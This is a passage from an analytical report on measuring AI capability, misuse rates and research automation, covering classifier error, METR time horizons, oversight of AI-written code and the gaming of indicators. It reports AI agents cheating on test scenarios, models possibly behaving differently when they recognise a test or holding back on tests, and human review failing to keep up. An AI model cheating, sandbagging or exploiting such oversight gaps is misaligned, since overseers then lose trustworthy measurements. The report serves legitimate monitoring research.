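The same caution applies to the most striking number from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score, and the share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. They infer that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The percentages would also fit a year in which the number of higher-risk accounts did not change:

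| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Medium risk or higher | 174 | 174 |
| Low risk | 346 | 138 |
| Share at medium risk or higher | 33% | 56% |

These counts are invented, except for their total of 832. An increase in requests for help with searching a network and extracting data from it also supports Guru and colleagues' interpretation. But those figures also describe the selected accounts, so the 56% should not serve as an estimate of how dangerous Claude's users are in general.

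An absence of known misuse cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers. This may be because the safeguards worked, because attackers did not yet need these models, or because Anthropic did not detect the misuse.

### Rates that OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

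| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs. Although these people are not misusing anything, the measurement problem is the same as for misuse, because a provider has to find a very rare kind of conversation among billions of messages. The figures are a useful precedent for publishing misuse rates. At the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, a scale that case studies would not have shown.

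The figures also show why a rate needs a stated unit and period. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, because most of what an affected person writes is about something else. The share of users can also be higher over a month than over a week. A weekly rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis would become about 0.28% over four weeks if different people were affected each week, but would stay at 0.07% if they were always the same people.

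OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also says that to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for, it has to accept some false positives.

### Correcting for classifier error

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The conversations it flags are a mixture of true cases and mistakes:

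flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.12% of conversations, or 1,200 in a million, and has a sensitivity of 80%. With a specificity of 99.9%, it wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless conversations. That leaves 200 true cases among the flags. Since the classifier catches only 80% of true cases, there must be about 250 in total, a prevalence of 0.025%. Small changes in specificity have a huge effect on the answer:

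| Specificity | Wrong flags per million | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | 1,200 | 0% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.025% | 17% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 0.088% | 58% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.15% | 100% |

For the same number of flags, a specificity of 99.95% implies three and a half times as much misuse as one of 99.9%. A provider would need a very large test to tell the two apart. If its classifier flagged five of 10,000 conversations known to be harmless, the best estimate of specificity would be 99.95%, but the 95% interval would run from about 99.88% to 99.98%. The estimated prevalence of misuse could then be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.13%.

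Sensitivity is difficult to measure for a different reason. Staff can test the classifier on examples of misuse and count how many it catches, but misuse by people trying to avoid detection will probably be harder to catch.

Changes in prevalence over time are somewhat easier to measure. If the flag rate rises from 0.12% to 0.16% and the classifier's error rates stay the same, prevalence has risen by about 0.05 percentage points at either specificity. The proportional change is still uncertain. At 99.9% specificity, misuse has tripled, from 0.025% to 0.075%, while at 99.95% it has grown by 57%. When a provider replaces its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while, so that people can tell whether a jump in the flag rate came from users or from the new classifier.

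### Random audits

A provider can check its classifier by having trained people read a random sample of conversations. The main obstacle is that misuse is rare. If the true prevalence were 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about five cases, and a count of five gives a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.12%. Reviewers would have to read 200,000 conversations to find about 100 cases.

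Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately is more efficient. In the earlier example of a million conversations with 1,200 flags, suppose reviewers read 300 of the flagged ones and confirm 50, which suggests about 200 true cases among all the flags. If they then read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no true cases, the rate among unflagged conversations could still be up to about 0.03% at 95% confidence, so the classifier could have missed as many as 300 cases. The total is therefore between about 200 and 500.

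Most of that uncertainty comes from the conversations the classifier didn't flag, so reading more of the flagged ones would do little to reduce it. Reading extra conversations that scored just below the threshold would help more, because missed cases are most likely there. If reviewers read one in ten of those, each case they find counts as ten in the estimate. They should still read some low-scoring conversations, in case the classifier misses a whole type of misuse.

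Human review is also imperfect. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In cybersecurity, a criminal and a professional hired to test a company's defences may ask for the same thing. Anthropic runs a verification programme for such professionals because reviewers may not be able to tell from a transcript who has permission. An audit should therefore have two people judge each difficult case and report how often they disagree.

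### Comparing two detectors

A provider can also estimate what it has missed from the overlap between two detection methods, as researchers can with two lists of incidents. Ecologists, who use the same calculation to count animals, call it capture–recapture:

estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose a provider confirms 300 misusers in a month through classifiers and 120 through outside tips, with 45 people on both lists. The estimated total is 300 × 120 ÷ 45 = 800 misusers. The provider has found 375 different people, so both methods missed about 425.

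As with incident lists, the estimate is reliable only if the two methods are independent, and careless people tend to be caught by both. Imagine 1,000 misusers, half of them careless and half careful:

| | Number | Caught by classifiers | Caught through tips | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 500 | 60% | 40% | 120 |
| Careful | 500 | 10% | 5% | 2.5 |

Classifiers would find 350 people and tips would find 225, with about 122 on both lists, so the formula would estimate a total of about 640. That estimate would miss more than a third of the misusers, most of them careful ones, who may be the most dangerous. Estimating the two groups separately would correct the total in this example, but a provider would first have to know who was careful.

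If investigators start from the classifier's flags, their list will overlap too much with the classifier's, and the estimate of total misuse will be too low. The second list should therefore come from a source such as police reports or other companies. But if classifiers cover mainly chat and outside tips concern mainly the API, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

### What providers cannot detect

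Methods based on a provider's records cannot count people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because these users need no account and no company logs their requests. This gap has probably grown. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and Asplund puts Chinese open models alone at more than half by mid-2026. Those figures cover only requests sent through a router, so they show that open models have become popular but don't measure private use, which could be much larger or smaller.

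Bans can reduce a provider's measured misuse by more than they reduce actual misuse. If a provider bans 1,000 people for misuse and 600 of them continue it with an open model, the provider's count of misusers falls by 1,000, but the total number falls by only 400.

Some misusers come back or spread their work among several companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The group had returned and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. If two providers each counted the group, their combined reports would show two misusers instead of one. Conversely, a criminal could ask one company's model for half of a program and another's for the rest, and each half might look harmless.

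Misuse of a stolen account is counted against the wrong customer. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key, the password that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An analyst counting accounts would have blamed an innocent company. Providers could reduce these problems by sharing identifying details about the people they ban, as some already do in individual investigations.

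### Objections to publishing rates

The most serious objection is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, finances and employers, and a company shouldn't pass that on. A prevalence figure is only a percentage, so a provider can publish it without showing outsiders any conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups received only aggregated results, and Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Random audits are harder to defend because someone has to read the sampled conversations. A provider can limit the intrusion by removing names first, using a small trained team and telling users about the audits.

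A second worry is that publishing details of misuse would teach people how to do it. Anthropic shared most of the categories that showed violations of its rules but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. A monthly rate for a category as broad as "attempted fraud" would not teach anyone how to commit fraud.

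Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish these figures. Usage totals can help competitors, and a provider that looks hard for misuse will report more of it than a careless rival. Publishing percentages without totals would address much of the first concern. The second is harder to address, because no company wants to be the only one with a bad number. If providers also had to publish their classifiers' sensitivity and their audit results, readers could easily recognise a low rate that came from a weak detector. Common definitions would help too, since Anthropic's seven areas of misuse include distillation, and combining it with fraud in one total would mix copying of the product with harm to the public.

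The last objection is cost. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive to run, partly because each new dataset needed a privacy review before researchers could see it. The company hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the programme. Publishing a fixed set of monthly rates should be much cheaper than open-ended research, since reviewers could approve the questions and format once, then check only that each release followed them.

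## Capability tests and company records as direct measures

Rents, adverts and incident reports are indirect measures of AI capability and risk. More directly, an evaluator can test a model's hacking ability, and a company can look up how much of its research its own AI does. Outsiders would need proxies much less if they received such measurements every month. But good tests are slow and expensive to build, and companies largely decide when anyone sees the results.

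### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A score of 60% has no obvious meaning outside the test, whereas most people have some idea of what a two-hour job involves. The calculation has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at two and eight hours count as four hours.
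3. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
5. The time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours, the curve is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.6, it is about 10 hours. Predicted success is 77% on tasks of 2.5 hours and 23% on tasks of 40 hours. It is 80% at about two hours, which is why 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons.

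A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about one dangerous task would need to know which of these groups it falls in.

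The human timings are the weakest part of the method. METR's contractors lack an employee's background knowledge of the project, so a company's own staff would probably be faster. This makes models look better relative to staff than they are. Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, because the average leaves out people who struggled and gave up. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead.

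Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

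Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters most to someone using the time horizon to test another indicator. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so later models had to cross the flat stretch, and the choice of scale probably accounts for some of the rise in those years. An outside series that seemed to predict that rise may therefore have predicted little real improvement in capability.

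### The November 2026 results

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than the published estimate. However, those two task lengths come from different sets of tasks, so they should not be joined into one trend line.

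The second half of that report's title states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR's task suite shows why. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

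Adding longer tasks postpones the problem, but the cost rises with task length. Suppose METR added 50 tasks of 40 hours each and paid people to attempt each one four times. That would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work, and cost $800,000 at $100 an hour. If the best model's horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass 40 hours in about two months.

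METR has also added tasks that call for judgement and that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. These grades show improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

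The gap between test tasks and real work remains large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If a 50% horizon applied to that work, it would be around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. The models and methods differ, so the ratio is only rough. Success also varied widely by task. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running models efficiently.

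Researchers can also measure how much faster people work with each new model. METR used to compare developers working with and without AI, but some began refusing to take part or withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

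METR could repeat this test whenever a strong model comes out. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be about 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. This is a promising basis for a regular series, but so far it is one pilot on one task, and AI does best at checkable work like making a program run faster.

### Trackers that cover many models

METR studies a few models closely, while other organisations test more models in less depth. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, publishes a quarterly *Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report* on models from 15 developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia tests each model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, then combines the results into a risk index. The first edition, in late 2025, found that the highest index had risen in all four domains over the previous year.

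An index that combines ability with safeguards is reasonable for judging a model as its developer sells it, but less suitable for early warning. If a model becomes much better at planning a cyberattack and also refuses more often, the index may not change, yet anyone who gets around the refusals gets all of the added ability. The two scores are more useful as separate series.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0%, so a single figure for each company would hide most of the variation.

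If the tracker's 25 scenarios have equal numbers of runs, each accounts for 4% of the total. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1% could therefore come from occasional cheating in every scenario or near-constant cheating in one. These would call for different responses, and the second might disappear from the results if Gray Swan replaced that scenario. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The tracker is too new to show a trend, and its value as an indicator will depend on Gray Swan keeping enough scenarios unchanged to show one.

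### Why published scores lag

Testing more often would do little by itself to get information to the public sooner. A public model usually stays the same until its developer updates it, so weekly tests would mostly produce the same score. Outsiders have to wait for new models to learn more.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Developers generally announce scores at release, and METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, even if it started testing earlier. A 15-day wait between release and METR's result may therefore follow a much longer period of internal use that outsiders can't measure.

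Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed that companies "release their highest internal benchmark score at some calendar time cadence", perhaps every three months, according to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*. Suppose a developer finishes a model in early January and releases it in early August. At present the public may learn its scores seven months late, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, information that old understates capability almost fourfold. With a quarterly deadline, the scores would be out by the end of March.

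Reporting on a fixed schedule would also help outsiders interpret a gap between releases. When a company releases nothing for half a year, outsiders can't tell whether its research has stalled or it is keeping a stronger model to itself. Cotra is particularly concerned about a leader so far ahead that it can sell products only slightly better than its rivals' and keep its most capable models secret. An unchanged quarterly score would be evidence of a stall, provided the company reported honestly.

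A company that wanted a low score could give the model few tools or little time, so companies would have to report how they ran the test, and an outside evaluator should occasionally repeat it. The rules would also have to cover models still in training, or a developer could avoid reporting a model by never declaring it finished. The test also needs to be hard enough that the best models score well below 100%, because a quarterly rise from 97% to 98% provides almost no information about how much stronger the new model is.

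Milestone announcements are a poor substitute for scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Two months later, the reported success rate on unaided tasks of two to four hours was 46%. The two statements are compatible because the first allows human direction, but only the 46% is a rate that OpenAI could report again next quarter.

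### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A defender extrapolating the trend would have expected this level of exploitation around November, and even with a six-month safety margin would have been ready about a month late.

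It is worth asking whether anything outside the company moved first.

| Series | What it showed before April 2026 | Did it point to hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 rents | Up 38% from October to March | No |
| Anthropic's job adverts | A policy role on chemical weapons and explosives | No |
| Misuse reports | A largely autonomous cyberattack, described in November 2025 | Yes, but with an earlier model |
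| Forecasts compared with results | Cybench scores 20 percentage points above the median forecast for 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic's own tests | Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber evaluations | Yes |

Rents rose first, but SemiAnalysis attributed much of the rise to use of models already on sale, and a memory shortage also contributed. The adverts pointed to a different danger. API usage could not have helped because nobody outside the company was using Mythos.

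The two most relevant signs both came from direct tests. Chan and colleagues mention the saturated evaluations as an example of how quickly tests stop being useful, but the saturation was also a warning. Once a model gets the top score on every hacking test its developer has, nobody can say how far the next model will exceed that level, so a cautious observer should have widened the range of possibilities. However, none of these signs showed how large the jump would be or when it would happen.

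METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, after the announcement, with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. So the best-known direct measure was late and could not establish how far ahead the model was on METR's scale.

This is one case, and the list of candidates draws on hindsight. Still, Mythos was a large enough jump that rents and adverts would have reflected it if they were good at detecting jumps in a specific dangerous ability.

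### Company records of automated research

The growth rate of AI capability could change if AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI. METR tried to measure this in its assessment at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution. The interval was about 1.3 to 3 times. A year of progress at the old rate would take a little over nine months at the low end and four months at the high end.

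That was a single investigation, but Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could record routinely, including the researcher headcounts already discussed. Five of the others show what such records could add.

**Capital share of research spending.** This is the cost of computing as a percentage of everything a company spends on research and development:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

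If a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on staff and other costs, computing's share of the total is 60%. As AI takes over work from people, that share should rise. For example, if spending on computing rises to $900 million and other costs fall to $300 million, the share becomes 75%.

Companies already have these figures in their accounts, so this is one of the easiest metrics to collect, but it is also easy to misread. If the price of computing rose by 38%, as one-year H100 rents did between October 2025 and March 2026, the first company's share would rise from 60% to 67% without any automation. A larger training run would have a similar effect.

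Data on a company's compute distribution, meaning how it divides its chips among different uses, would help explain a rise in capital share. Chan and colleagues would separate the stages of training from evaluation, experiments, serving customers and "internal inference", which includes running the company's own coding and research agents. Automation is a likely cause of the rise if the increase comes from internal inference, but probably not if it comes from training.

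The main weakness is that the computing needed per task changes with efficiency. If agents do twice as much research but each task takes a third of the computing, internal inference falls by a third even though automation has increased. The breakdown is also among the most commercially sensitive metrics, since rivals would learn from it how a company divides its resources.

Measures of how long agents run have a related problem. OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity.

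**Researcher time.** Software could classify what is on researchers' screens to record how they spend their day. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and checking their work would be strong evidence of automation in practice, which no benchmark can provide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has a section on how researchers allocate their time, so at least one company already collects similar data.

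The same records can show whether human review is keeping up with AI's work. Suppose researchers increase the time they spend reviewing that work from 10 hours a week to 12, while the amount of work quadruples. The average review time for each piece of work falls by 70%, even though total review time rises by 20%. The records don't capture thinking done away from the screen, and they can't show whether someone was reading carefully or had just left a window open. Employees may also reasonably object to the monitoring, which is a reason to report only averages for large groups.

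**AI use in high-stakes decisions.** Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, flagged a risk that changed the outcome or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged.

A company could automate nearly all its coding and still have people choose every direction of research. This metric is the most likely of the five to detect when that stops being true. But it relies on people judging their own dependence on AI, and they may prefer to understate it. Major decisions are also rare. If AI's recommendations settled 4 of 20 decisions in one quarter and 7 of 20 in the next, the difference could easily be chance. A company would also be reluctant to publish records that reveal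 its strategy.

To track defects that escape review, a company would take a random sample of AI-produced work, such as code changes or data analyses, and record who checked each item, what was wrong with it, how serious the fault was and when somebody found it. Errors found only after review are the most informative because they show where oversight has failed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
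| AI-written code changes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share with a defect | 10% | 10% |
| Share of defects that review catches | 80% | 60% |
| Defects that escape | 20 | 200 |

In this invented example, AI writes code as well as before, but busier reviewers catch fewer defects. The escape rate rises from 2% to 4% of changes, and the number of escaped defects grows tenfold. Someone who measured only the quality of the AI's code would miss the problem.

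This is the most direct measure of failing oversight, and it takes the most work to collect. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in a program, but not always on what counts as an error in a scientific analysis. Subtle faults may never surface. Some faults take months to surface, so the latest quarter will look better than it was, as it does in incident databases.

Chan and colleagues admit that outsiders would find these records hard to verify. Whether a record leads or lags depends on what it is used to predict. Many of the metrics lag behind automation, but last month's record could still reveal faster progress that won't reach the public for another six months.

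### Code that AI both writes and reviews

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Cotra thinks it matters more to know what share of pull requests AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which someone other than the proposer normally reviews before it takes effect.

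Two companies could each have AI write 80% of their changes and still differ on Cotra's measure. The measure would be zero at the first company if people review all the AI-written changes, and 60% at the second if AI handles the review for three-quarters of them. The usual headline figure would be 80% for both, although most new code at the second company would reach the product with little human involvement.

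The measure should be easy to collect because code-management software already logs who proposed and approved each change, but "mostly" needs a strict definition. A person who clicks "approve" after an AI review has technically reviewed the change. Companies could address this by recording how long the person looked at it or whether they altered anything. Pull requests also vary in size, so a hundred trivial corrections could count for more than one change to how a model is trained.

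Anthropic has published a less demanding measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads". It reported a share of 26% for August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

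One study measured human oversight in leading open-source AI projects, whose code and review discussions are public, using data up to June 2026. The volume of code had increased, and people were writing fewer review comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line than other code. Public review records are one of the few ways to observe human oversight without asking a company's permission, and a program could update the figures every day.

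Comments per line can fall without reviewers becoming less attentive. If comments rise from 100 to 120 while the code grows from 10,000 lines to 30,000, the rate falls by 60% even though reviewers wrote more. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose, or tidier code that needs fewer comments. Open-source projects may not resemble frontier developers, which can pay staff to review. The result is stronger evidence of a growing review load than of more missed faults. Showing that reviewers miss more faults would require the defect records that Chan and colleagues propose.

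Bodkin and colleagues would test understanding directly by having independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The share of teams that pass could become an indicator. Measuring it would be slower and more expensive than counting comments, but the result would be much harder to explain away.

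### Could better indicators settle the argument?

Toner and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, after a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They make a strong case for collecting more data, because existing benchmarks do not show how far AI research is automated and the rest of the public evidence depends on what companies choose to release. They worry most that research could accelerate enormously inside a company while outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are already in use.

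They are much less confident that data would settle whether an "intelligence explosion" is coming, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very high levels of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new evidence can fit both views.

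The share of research work that AI does is hard to interpret. In a simple model, AI does 90% of the work in practically no time, and people must still do the remaining 10% at the old speed. Research can then go at most 10 times as fast as before. If AI takes over half of what remains, the limit doubles to 20 times, although the automated share has risen by only five percentage points. The 90% figure can't settle whether to expect an explosion, because people who expect one would say that little is left to automate, while sceptics would reply that the last 10% is the hardest part and may stay with people for decades.

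METR's experience at Anthropic supports this doubt. METR had far better access than the public, but it says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let more people examine the evidence, but they might still have disagreed about it.

The dispute is partly about levels of automation that nobody has reached, so past data can narrow it but not settle it. The most useful evidence would track the metrics alongside the growth rate of capability. If the automated share of research rose for a year, an unchanged growth rate would strengthen the case for a bottleneck, and a rising one would strengthen the case for an explosion. Governments don't have to wait for the dispute to be settled, because a doubling in the pace of progress is enough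 to halve the time they have to prepare, whatever happens afterward.

### Direct measures compared with outside proxies

| Measure | Speed | Validity | Cost | Company consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Weeks after a model's release | Good for checkable software tasks, weaker for other work | High and rising | Needed only for unreleased models |
| Best internal scores on a calendar | Up to about three months after a gain | As good as the tests and the effort put into them | Low, since developers already run tests | Essential |
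| Records of automated research | Days inside the company, longer outside | Good for the extent of automation, uncertain for its effect on progress | Low for spending, high for defects | Essential |
| Review data from open-source projects | Daily | Weak for frontier developers | Low | Not needed |
| Rents, adverts and preprints | Hours to weeks | Weak for specific dangerous abilities | Low | Mostly not needed |

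More frequent direct measurement of AI capabilities would make most outside proxies for them unnecessary. If a developer published a good, recent test of its model's hacking ability, nobody would need to estimate that ability from chip rents. But the best direct measures depend on companies agreeing to share them, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

A law could require developers to report instead of relying on their consent, but someone would still need grounds to doubt a false report. Outside data can provide those grounds. If a developer's quarterly test scores stayed flat while it filled two new data centres with chips and stopped publishing on a subject it had just hired for, an evaluator would have good reason to ask to rerun the tests.

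## How indicators are gamed

Honest drift occurs when an indicator stops tracking its target without anyone intending it to. For example, Google's flu model failed partly because people's search habits changed. In strategic distortion, somebody alters the indicator's reading on purpose, or behaves differently because others are watching it.

An analyst can correct for drift by comparing the proxy with the target again and adjusting the formula. This works less well against distortion, because the people causing it can adapt to the new formula. Distortion also tends to be worst where a reading has consequences. Suppose a law requires an outside audit of any model that scores 70 or more on a hacking test, and 14 models score from 65 to 69 while only three score from 70 to 74. If each model were equally likely to land in either range, 14 or more of the 17 would score below 70 less than 1% of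 the time. Drift would not explain this imbalance, because it is unrelated to the legal threshold.

Bunching of this kind doesn't prove that anyone lied, since a developer might really hold a model back to avoid an audit. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of airlines, which began treating regulators' limit on flight crews' working hours as a target.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

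*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, of which only the last, adversarial Goodhart, requires an opponent.

The regressional form comes from noise. If a measure equals the true quantity plus luck, then choosing the highest readings also selects for luck. Suppose models' true hacking ability has a standard deviation of 10 points on some test, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. On average, only 80% of a model's lead over the average score is real (10² ÷ (10² + 5²)), so a model that scores 20 points above average is probably about 16 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that this form is the easiest to beat because a statistician can make this correction. But the correction is right only on average, and it can't show which model was lucky.

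In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, METR's longest time horizons are unreliable because its tasks are too easy for some models.

The causal form arises when the person using the measure intervenes and breaks its link to the target. For example, a government might cap chip rents by law because it regards rising rents as a sign of a dangerous race. The rent index would stop rising, but developers would train as much as before, and the index would no longer show how scarce computing power is.

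The adversarial form involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the indicator. If people who use a chatbot for fraud learn which phrases its classifier catches, they will avoid those phrases, and the flag rate will fall while fraud continues. Rewards can also make an indicator misleading. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

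### Who gains from a wrong reading

| Who | What they want | Likely effect on indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Developers dealing with investors | To look capable | Benchmark scores and usage figures go up |
| Developers dealing with regulators | To look safe | Dangerous-capability scores, misuse rates and incident reports go down |
| Traders | To profit from a bet on an index | Compute prices go up or down, depending on the bet |
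| Misusers | To avoid detection | Flag rates and counts of banned accounts go down |
| Campaigners | To draw attention to a danger | Incident counts go up |
| Governments with secret programmes | To hide them | Papers, job adverts and recorded chip purchases go down |
| AI systems under test | Depends on their training | Scores go up if they cheat, or down if they hold back |

Developers have reason to want high scores on coding tests and low scores on hacking tests. These aims conflict because coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so scores on the two usually rise together. If a new model is much better at coding but no better at hacking, an analyst can suspect that the developer removed material on hacking from the training data or put little effort into the hacking test. Repeating the test independently would help to show which.

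Developers can also have a motive to exaggerate dangerous capabilities, because a frightening hacking score advertises a powerful model. This is partly why people asked whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Governments may likewise want rivals to think a programme is larger than it is.

Campaigners can raise an incident count without inventing cases, by searching harder for the harm they care about. Paying for reports would be riskier, because if a charity offered $100 for each documented failure of an AI agent, some people would provoke failures to collect the money. Companies that oppose regulation have an incentive to lower the count by arguing that reported cases were not the AI's fault.

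People who misuse AI usually don't care about the statistics and only want to avoid being caught, but avoiding detection lowers a flag rate just as much as trying to lower it would.

### Moving a compute price index

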